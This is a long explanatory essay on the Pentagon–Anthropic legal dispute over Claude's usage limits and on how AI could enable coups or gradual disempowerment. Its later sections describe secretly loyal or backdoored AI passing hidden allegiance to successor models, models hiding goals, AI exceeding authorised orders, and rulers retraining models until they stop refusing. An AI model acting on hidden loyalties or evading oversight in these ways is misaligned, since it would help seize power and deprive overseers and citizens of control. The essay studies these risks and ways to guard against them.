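In the California case, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its public criticism. The Pentagon had first said that Anthropic might disable Claude during a war. It backed away from this claim after Anthropic showed that it lacked the access to do so, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The Pentagon still claimed that it could not trust Anthropic, but Lin thought the government's own words showed that this distrust came from the company's public criticism. Hegseth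 had accused Anthropic of a "master class in arrogance", and Michael's memorandum complained of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The two limits had been in place for two years, during which the Pentagon had given Anthropic a top-secret clearance.

Lin also struck down Trump's order to the agencies and Hegseth's ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic, but she wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that had supported Anthropic in court, welcomed the ruling. Guariglia (2026), a member of its staff, notes in *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* that the ruling did not decide whether a company's limits on how others use its technology count as protected speech.

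In the D.C. Circuit's majority opinion, Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, gave "manipulate" its ordinary meaning and concluded that Anthropic manipulates how Claude works by training it to refuse some tasks. The judges saw no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but held that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". They accepted the Pentagon's fear that a "critical defense system" relying on Claude might "fail to engage", as quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

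Anthropic's lack of a remote off-switch did not settle the matter for them, because the military would need new versions of Claude and Anthropic could train new refusals into each one. The opinion also noted that such restrictions had already stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users. Lin described one such case at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, which was using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The case is weak evidence that the separate military version would fail in combat.

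The rulings can coexist because the older law requires an adversary and its wording suggests hostile intent, while the D.C. Circuit held that the newer law requires neither. The court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the older law.

The two rulings are harder to reconcile on the government's motive. Lin found that the government was retaliating against speech. Katsas found that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic because the company rejected a contract term, not because of its advocacy. Both findings can stand because the courts were judging different measures. Katsas's explanation is plausible for removing Claude from military systems, which a customer might do after negotiations fail. It does not explain why Hegseth tried to stop contractors from using Claude in non-military business.

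Together, the rulings let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' military work, but they do not ban Claude across the government, according to an Associated Press report on myMotherLode.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who had called the designation a "spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May, dissented. She argued that "manipulate", like the words around it, should mean something deceptive or subversive. On the majority's reading, she wrote, the next supplier would have to agree "to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* warns that the ruling could apply to a software company merely because it can cut off a customer who doesn't pay.

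On 13 October, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, if necessary before all its judges. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's wording pointed to a narrower threat. On 18 November, the government opposed the request, saying the case raised no legal question of broad importance, as Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

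### Why an elected government should decide

Voters can remove a president, Congress can forbid a military operation or refuse to fund it, and courts can stop an unlawful one. Nobody elected Amodei. If his company can forbid lawful surveillance, another company could forbid something that most voters want, such as defending an ally. Democracies do not let generals veto lawful policies they dislike, and a contractor has even less right to do so. When the D.C. Circuit ruled, Michael wrote that "no private company will insert their opinions in the chain of command".

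Commanders also need to know that their software will work. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the Pentagon could call them in real time to ask for an exception to one of the limits. They may have meant to be flexible, but an officer facing incoming missiles has no time to phone a company. Military Times reported that, in the majority's words, Hegseth had raised the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down during operations.

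These are good reasons for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, and Anthropic never disputed that. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help move the military to another supplier. He also accepted that the military makes its own operational decisions, and said his exceptions concerned only "high-level usage areas", according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. According to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*, the Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose. If so, the two limits would have made little difference to it, although accepting them might have encouraged other suppliers to demand their own.

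"All lawful uses" also leaves open who decides what is lawful. When Trump sent the National Guard into American cities in 2025, the Supreme Court did not rule against him until more than six months after the first deployment. Under the Pentagon's clause, the Pentagon's own lawyers would decide until a court ruled. In a secret programme, the people affected might never learn enough to sue.

### Why the law may not be enough

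Anthropic argued that AI reduces the labour surveillance requires and so makes possible forms of it that "existing law was not written to address". American law restricts the government more tightly when it collects information itself than when it uses information it can buy. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told a senator that it bought phone location data and did not think it needed a warrant to search it. Its staff had received permission to search the data for devices in the United States only five times in two and a half years.

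Suppose an agency bought records on 260 million American adults, and an analyst took an hour to read each person's file. Reading every file once a year, at 2,000 working hours per analyst, would take

260,000,000 ÷ 2,000 = 130,000 analysts.

That is more than the Stasi's full-time staff. If a model could read a file for ten cents, the same job would cost $26 million. A law that permits this was tolerable while no agency could afford the analysts, but it becomes much more dangerous once software can read the files. The model would make many mistakes, and officers would still have to act on what it found, but the agency would have a file on everyone whenever it wanted.

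New legislation from Congress would be much better protection than a contract with Anthropic, which binds only users of Claude and whose terms Anthropic can change whenever it likes. Until Congress acts, though, a contract may be the only rule that covers the gap in the law.

Anthropic's argument about autonomous weapons was simpler. It said that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that mistakes would have grave consequences. This is a reason to wait, and it will weaken as models improve. At the hearing, the judges counted the same weakness against Anthropic. Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But every large language model has this problem, so it gives the Pentagon no reason to prefer one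 of Anthropic's rivals, and it is a reason not to let any of these models control weapons.

### Refusal by the model itself

A contract restricts a customer only if the customer keeps its word, but a model can refuse a task when it is asked to do it. In January 2026 Anthropic published what it calls Claude's constitution, a description of the values and behaviour it tries to train into the model. In a passage that resembles La Boétie's argument, the constitution observes that people who seized power illegitimately have needed "many human hands", such as soldiers, officials and employees, who could refuse to help. If AI systems replace those people, their ability to refuse no longer protects anyone.

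Anthropic therefore wants Claude to think of itself as one of the many hands needed to seize power. Claude should refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. Under the constitution, Claude should consider whether someone is gaining power by a fair process, remains answerable to courts and elections, and acts openly. Claude may decline to take part, but it should not secretly sabotage the work.

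Models could be better than people at refusing together. General Xu could not know whether other commanders would refuse with him. If Claude refuses to draw up a list of legislators to arrest, other copies with the same training will probably refuse too, and none of them risks a job or pension by refusing. But this uniformity also makes the check fragile. One round of retraining, or one trick that gets past the model's refusals, could work on every copy, whereas a ruler who wants an obedient army has to win over or replace many officers who judge for themselves.

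A model also has to recognise what it is helping with. In Seoul, Colonel Kim delayed the helicopters because nobody would clearly explain the purpose of the flight. Claude could ask what a task is for, but it usually cannot check the answer. Someone planning a coup could also divide the work into harmless-looking tasks, such as matching names to addresses and then planning bus routes.

The constitution may not fully apply inside the Pentagon. It covers Anthropic's general-access models and says that some specialised models don't entirely fit it. Anthropic built its government version of Claude to refuse less when handling classified material. Anthropic's contract and the model's training are separate safeguards, so Claude might not refuse a use that breaches the contract, and might refuse one that the contract allows.

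Even a model that refuses reliably gives little protection if the ruler can use another one. Deng's government replaced Xu within days, and OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon on the same day that Hegseth announced his ban. Changing suppliers still takes time. The Pentagon gave its departments 180 days to remove Claude, which would be too long for someone trying to seize power in a single night. But he could choose a more obedient model beforehand, or retrain one that anyone can download. The ban also showed other suppliers what refusing might cost them. Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

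Refusal would be a much stronger check if all the leading companies agreed on what their models should refuse, or if one company's model were so much better that the government could not do without it. Either would give companies the veto over government that the Pentagon objects to. A company that can train a model to refuse the president can also train it to obey the company. Under the constitution, Claude should refuse Anthropic too, but Anthropic writes the constitution, trains the model and can change both. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic would sabotage its own software. But governments have good reason to worry about hidden loyalties in models they did not train, and citizens have the same reason to worry about models their government trains.

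If companies publish what their models will refuse and outside experts test them, a secret loyalty in a model becomes harder to hide, and voters can see which limits a government is trying to remove. Congress could also require every model sold to the military to refuse certain tasks, such as helping to arrest legislators. Such a law would bind all suppliers equally and take the decision away from their executives. A president who wanted to break it would still control the Pentagon's purchasing, and on the D.C. Circuit's reading he could call a model's refusal a supply-chain risk while the lawsuits went on.

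## What would change if states needed far fewer people to use force

Anthropic wants Claude to refuse to help anyone seize power, because AI may replace the soldiers and officials who can refuse today. Researchers have described two ways this could play out if that happened. In one, a small group uses AI to overthrow a government, perhaps even in an established democracy. In the other, governments gradually stop serving people whose work and taxes they no longer need, without anyone planning it.

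### Coups without soldiers

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research institute that studies advanced AI, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe the risk of AI being used to carry out a coup. Like La Boétie, they start from the fact that even a dictator needs officials to run his government, soldiers to fight for him and a large workforce to keep the economy going. AI systems that could do all this work and were loyal to him alone would free him from that dependence.

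He might arrange this openly. In one of their scenarios, an army facing a dangerous rival hurriedly buys robots to replace its soldiers. The makers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which takes priority, so the robots carry out some of his illegal orders. In the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson suggests that American law might even allow an army of robots to obey the president alone, since the president is commander-in-chief and the constitution has no rules for such an army. Davidson thinks this would still violate the constitution's intent.

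The loyalty could also be secret. The head of an AI company could tell his systems to train their successors to serve him while appearing to serve their buyers. Each generation could pass this loyalty on to the next until the army was using systems loyal to him. Researchers have trained models to hide a goal until they can act on it, though in 2025 Forethought judged such deception to be basic and easy to detect. A small group might also gain sole access to the most capable AI and use it to plan a takeover, hack the army's machines or secretly build weapons.

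Plotters would not have to control a whole army. Coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters kept other units from intervening. Davidson, who applies Singh's theory of coups to machines, told AXRP that if 10% of an army's systems secretly obeyed a plotter and the other 90% did nothing in a constitutional crisis, the 10% would be enough. Machines that stay neutral in a crisis are therefore not a safe choice. Passive soldiers protected the Assembly in Seoul because Yoon needed them to act, but a plotter with his own machines would only need the other machines not to intervene.

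Davidson also explains why, as far as he knows, no arms manufacturer has used its own fighter planes to take over a country. A manufacturer would need soldiers to operate them, and it would have to conspire with the army's other suppliers. Autonomous weapons would remove the need for soldiers, and if one AI company pulled far ahead of its rivals, it might be the only supplier that mattered.

### States that no longer need their citizens

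Kulveit and colleagues describe a slower process. People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. They also do so without trying, because every economy and state so far has depended on human work and judgement. Governments built schools and extended political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and motivated soldiers. If a government badly mistreats the groups from which it recruits police and troops, those forces may let someone overthrow it.

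If AI did most of the work of soldiers and officials, a government would lose much less by neglecting its citizens. Competition would push governments to replace these people even if their leaders did not want to rule alone, because a state that kept them might fall behind one that replaced them. Elections might continue, crime might fall and public services might improve. But politicians would rely on AI to draft and interpret laws, and the police could predict protests and stop them before they grew.

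The closest thing to evidence comes from states that live on oil revenue instead of taxes. Michael Ross argues in *The Oil Curse* (2012) that since about 1980, oil-rich autocracies have been less likely than others to become democracies. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo studied countries over a much longer period in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) and found no such general effect. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Not needing taxes may therefore help autocrats stay in power more than it endangers established democracies. But oil states still need human soldiers and police, so they are weak evidence of what would happen in a state that needed neither.

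Pensioners are a better counterexample. Few of them work or fight, but democracies spend heavily on them, partly because they vote. Votes can protect people whose labour the state doesn't need, as long as the government has to accept election results. If a leader could use machines to defy those results, pensioners would lose that protection along with everyone else.

Events could prove any of the premises below wrong, but only the historical ones can be tested now.

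| Premise | Kind of claim | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| **Coups** | | |
| Rulers need many people, who may refuse | Historical | Mixed: refusal spread in Iran in 1979 but failed in Beijing |
| Machines will be able to replace them | Forecast | In Ukraine, machines do part of a soldier's work |
| Armies and governments will use such machines widely | Forecast | Both sides in Ukraine are automating under pressure |
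| The machines will obey one person or a small group | Depends on design and law | Nobody has fielded such an army |
| **Gradual disempowerment** | | |
| States serve citizens largely because they need them | Historical | Tilly's account of Europe, and disputed evidence from oil states |
| AI will replace most human work | Forecast | Labour's share of American output has stayed near 60% for over a century |
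| Votes and laws will not make up for the lost leverage | Forecast | Untested |

Kulveit and his co-authors also make the value judgement that it would be a great loss if people lived comfortably but could no longer steer their own society. Someone who cares only about living standards could accept all of their predictions and be much less worried.

### An illustrative calculation

A simple model shows how labour-saving machines could change a ruler's position. The numbers are illustrative and are not a forecast. Suppose a country has 50 million people and that controlling it takes 20 security personnel per 1,000 inhabitants, the disputed rule of thumb from studies of counterinsurgency. The ruler needs

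50,000,000 ÷ 1,000 × 20 = 1,000,000 people.

Suppose a ruler needs a million people to use force for him but has a loyal core of only 400,000. He has to fill the other 600,000 places with people who might refuse to fire on a crowd. If machines let one person do the work of ten, he needs only 100,000 people and can choose the most reliable quarter of his loyal core. The budget that once paid a million people could also pay each of these 100,000 ten times as much, before the cost of the machines.

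He would not need machines that good, because his 400,000 loyalists would be enough once machines let each of them do the work of two and a half people.

But machines do not save labour equally on every task. If they make people ten times as productive at a share *a* of the work and no better at the rest, the ruler needs

1,000,000 × (1 − 0.9 × *a*) people.

If *a* is one half, he needs 550,000, still more than he has. His loyal core would not be large enough until machines helped with two-thirds of the work. In Ukraine, machines watch, strike and carry supplies, but they hardly ever search a flat or guard a prisoner, and in Xinjiang the software gave officials more work. A ruler who wants to control people from day to day may therefore have to wait a long time for machines to reduce the number of people he needs by this much, but they could do so much sooner for one who only wants to clear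 the streets by killing people.

### Ten commanders or two

If states need fewer people to use force, there are fewer chances for someone to refuse. Suppose an operation can go ahead only if ten commanders all comply, and each independently has a 20% chance of refusing. The chance that all ten comply is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If machines reduce the number of commanders needed to two, the chance rises to 0.8², or 64%.

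The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that commanders decide independently. In practice, they watch one another and all hear the same rumours about who is winning. Suppose the ruler looks secure half the time, when each commander refuses with probability 0.02, and weak the other half, when each refuses with probability 0.38. Each commander still refuses 20% of the time on average, but the chance that all ten comply rises to 41%. If the other commanders always copy the first, the chance is 80%, however many there are.

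The ruler's ability to replace commanders who refuse matters just as much. Suppose each commander and deputy decides independently and has a 20% chance of refusing. If the ruler replaces every commander who refuses with a deputy, a post stays empty only when both refuse, which happens 4% of the time.

| | Chance that ten comply | Chance that two comply |
|---|---|---|
| Commanders refuse independently | 11% | 64% |
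| They respond to the same news | 41% | 67% |
| They all copy the first | 80% | 80% |
| They refuse independently, but he can replace each once | 66% | 92% |

A ruler who needs ten commanders but can replace those who refuse has a slightly better chance than one who needs only two but cannot replace them. General Xu's problem in Beijing was that he could be replaced. The model is also too strict in requiring every commander to comply. If any seven of the ten are enough, the ruler has an 88% chance of success even when commanders refuse independently and cannot be replaced.

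Machines would make the most difference where many people can each refuse independently and the ruler cannot easily replace them. They would make much less difference to a ruler whose officers already act together or who has plenty of deputies. Officers who act together can also hurt him, because when they turn against him, they may all turn at once.

Ten copies of one AI model resemble ten commanders who all copy the first, except that a ruler could test the model beforehand. Deng could find out whether Xu would refuse only by giving him the order. A ruler with a model could simulate the order thousands of times, retrain the model if it refused, and act only once he was confident it would obey, instead of taking a 20% risk. The refusals would warn other people only if they could see the tests.

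### Technicians and foreign suppliers

One objection is that machines would only change whom a ruler depends on. Robots need maintenance, electricity, chips and communication networks, and the people who provide these could refuse, just as soldiers can. The Afghan army struggled without the American contractors who maintained its aircraft, and the Shah's soldiers could occupy Iran's oilfields but not run them.

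An army of machines still depends on technicians, but they are a weaker check than soldiers. They work far from the people the machines hurt, and they may not know what a particular machine is for. A mechanics' strike would also take effect too slowly to stop a coup, because an army with charged batteries and a few weeks of spare parts can seize a capital long before its machines stop working. A strike matters more to a ruler who has to govern for years. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that handed power back when much of society would not cooperate, but he thinks sufficiently advanced AI could replace the people who refused.

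This would require robots far better than today's. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot cost about $18 an hour to run in 2025, and that mass production could bring this below $1. Cheap robots that could also repair one another would greatly weaken the objection, but only if they could do the job.

Most governments would also have to buy their chips and best models abroad. Foreign suppliers could refuse to support a coup, or keep an unpopular ruler in power for their own reasons. Imported AI could let a ruler avoid bargaining with his own people, as Tilly thought foreign weapons had let many armies do.

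### Machines that disobey, and opponents who own some

A ruler also can't be sure that AI would obey him. If tests showed that a model sometimes went beyond what its users had authorised, a general would have good reason not to arm it.

But a machine can be unreliable without having a conscience. It might exceed its orders and still fire on a crowd. Davidson argued on AXRP that a ruler who knew his AI was untrustworthy would be unwise to give it an army. One who wrongly trusted it could still carry out his coup, and might lose power to the machines afterwards. Unreliable AI therefore protects people only from rulers who recognise the danger and are able to wait. A leader who expects to lose office next month may accept a much larger risk than a company that can delay a product.

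Opponents will have AI as well. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, report that drone attacks by Mexican drug cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 107 in 2021 and 233 in 2022, with 260 in the first half of 2023. A state cannot keep cheap weapons to itself. But Kempkey and colleagues point out that so far human skill, rather than knowledge of AI, has spread from war zones.

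The cartels are also a poor model for people who want to protect a democracy. Armed drones help a group that is willing to fight, but do little for strikers or a crowd outside parliament. If every faction had its own machines, civil war would probably follow. Opponents would gain more from AI that could expose a plot early or find weaknesses in the ruler's software, since an army that runs on one system may have the same flaw in every machine. Forethought recommends giving many people access to AI that is good at strategy, but having several government bodies supervise the ability to design weapons. It warns that rising costs could otherwise leave the best systems with a handful of companies and officials.

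### Rulers who already have enough men

A more serious objection is that machines may add little to rulers' power if rulers can already find enough people to do terrible things. Deng found a replacement for Xu in Beijing, the Guards fired for two nights in Iran, and Putin pays for about 1,000 new recruits a day in Russia.

For such rulers, this is largely true of the killing itself, but machines would change their relationship with the people who do it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that dissatisfied supporters can abandon or overthrow a dictator, and that a loyal automated police and army would end his dependence on them. Iran's leaders have to keep the Guards content, and Putin armed Wagner because he needed its men. If machines replaced these forces, such a ruler would have less need to share money or power, and an unhappy inner circle would be less able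 to remove him.

The change could be much larger in democracies, because a leader with almost no loyal core has far more to gain from machines than one who already has the Guards. Few South Korean soldiers were willing to drag legislators out of parliament. Davidson thinks the military would give an American president hardly any help in an obvious seizure of power, because soldiers are loyal to the constitution and expect their colleagues to be. But troops did obey Trump's disputed orders to enter American cities in 2025, so that loyalty protects people less against gradual or legally ambiguous steps than against an obvious coup.

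### AI that obeys the law

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers design AI agents to obey human laws. An earlier forum post, *Law-Following AI 1*, defines such a system as one that rigorously follows a set of human rules as if it were a person bound by them, whether or not the person giving it orders wants it to. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) explains that under the proposal, AI agents could have legal duties without the full rights of legal persons. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) calls for governments to verify that agents will obey the law, even when told not to, before giving them any government power.

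Building machines to follow the law could work better than threatening people with punishment. An American officer who obeys an illegal deployment order can hope for a pardon, but the prospect of a pardon would not change what a machine does. The proposal would help most when an order is flagrantly illegal. South Korea's constitution clearly lets the Assembly vote to end martial law, so a law-following machine should have refused an order to keep its members out.

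Many orders are not clearly legal or illegal. Judges disagreed, for example, about whether Trump's use of the National Guard in 2025 was lawful. Forethought considers several ways for AI systems to handle such ambiguity, all of them risky. If the systems follow what the people who wrote a rule secretly intended, those people get too much power. If they always defer to a court or committee, its members could use them to take over. If they judge for themselves, someone may find a loophole nobody foresaw. Forethought mainly advises testing the systems on as many strange and controversial cases as possible before deploying them.

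A ruler can also change the law first to make a cruel order legal. When Iran's National Security Council reportedly ordered the security forces to end the protests without restraint, a machine that followed Iranian law might have treated the order as valid. Human soldiers sometimes refuse cruel orders even when they are legal. If machines that always followed the law replaced them, the population would lose that protection, unless the designers built in human rights that no government could set aside.

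Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, doubts that law can restrain autonomous AI at all, partly because sanctions have no effect on it. O'Keefe and his co-authors want AI to be built to obey the law without the threat of sanctions, and courts can still punish the people who make and use it. But Veitch warns that governments that use AI on their own citizens are reluctant to reveal how it works. That reluctance would make it harder to verify that a police robot obeys the law.

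O'Keefe and colleagues call their article only a first step. More than forty scholars discussed law-following AI at a workshop in August 2025, and the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) summarises the discussion without trying to present a consensus. A government that does not want law-following machines can refuse to buy them, as the Pentagon refused to accept Anthropic's limits.

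### Several suppliers and several controllers

Forethought recommends that armies buy autonomous systems from several companies, and that those companies build them with AI from different developers. Then no single company could take over an army by making the systems secretly loyal to the company.

Whether using several suppliers also restrains a head of state depends on how the army divides the work among them. Suppose there are three suppliers, and each one's machines independently refuse an illegal order with probability 0.2. If a coup needs all three, the chance that none refuses is 0.8³, or 51%. If it needs only one, the chance that at least one obeys is above 99%. An army that can switch freely between suppliers is safer from a disloyal company, but a disloyal president can also switch away from a supplier whose machines refuse. To protect against both, each supplier would have to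 provide something the others could not replace quickly, and generals would have good military reasons to dislike that.

Dividing control among people is simpler. Forethought suggests leaving small groups of machines under separate junior officers, or requiring several people to approve orders to a large group, perhaps with a court able to veto illegal orders. Machines may allow two commanders to run an operation, but a legislature can still require ten. In the independent case above, requiring ten cuts the chance that everyone complies from 64% to 11%. The benefit would be much smaller if the president could appoint and dismiss all ten, so some should answer to someone else.

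Forethought also proposes a remote off-switch that does not depend on the AI's own judgement. A switch that only the president could use would not protect against a coup by the president. Giving parliament or a court access too would let them stop the machines during a coup, but an enemy who stole the code could disarm the country in a war.

### Keeping people in domestic forces

More speculatively, Forethought suggests that autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens. Only a human army would be allowed to deal with an uprising. This rule is much easier to understand than a general duty to obey the law, and anyone who saw an armed robot facing demonstrators would know someone was breaking it.

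But the rule would not cover drones with human pilots or software that finds the organisers of a protest. Machines bought for a foreign war could also be used against the country's own population, and Forethought warns that what machines can do matters more than what they are for. A stricter version would also require a minimum number of people in the police and limit how many armed machines each officer could control. That would make policing more expensive, and officers would still have to take risks that robots could take instead. A country facing a violent insurgency might reasonably reject the stricter version for these reasons.

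A determined ruler could repeal any of these limits, but he would usually have to do it in public, before he had the machines he wanted. That would give legislators, judges and officers time to react while he still needed people. Forethought also expects many potential plotters to be opportunists who would give up if a coup were difficult. It is less convincing when it argues that uncertainty about who could seize power gives even powerful leaders good reason to support the safeguards, since a president who already commands the army knows that he is in a better position than most to do so.

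None of this would do much about gradual disempowerment, which can happen without anyone giving an illegal order. If people lost their wages to AI, a government could tax AI companies and share out the money. Kulveit and colleagues warn that this would make citizens depend on the state for their income just as the state stopped depending on them. Giving people shares in the companies might make their income depend less on each year's government budget. But a government that no longer needed its citizens, and had machines to enforce its decisions, could take the shares back.
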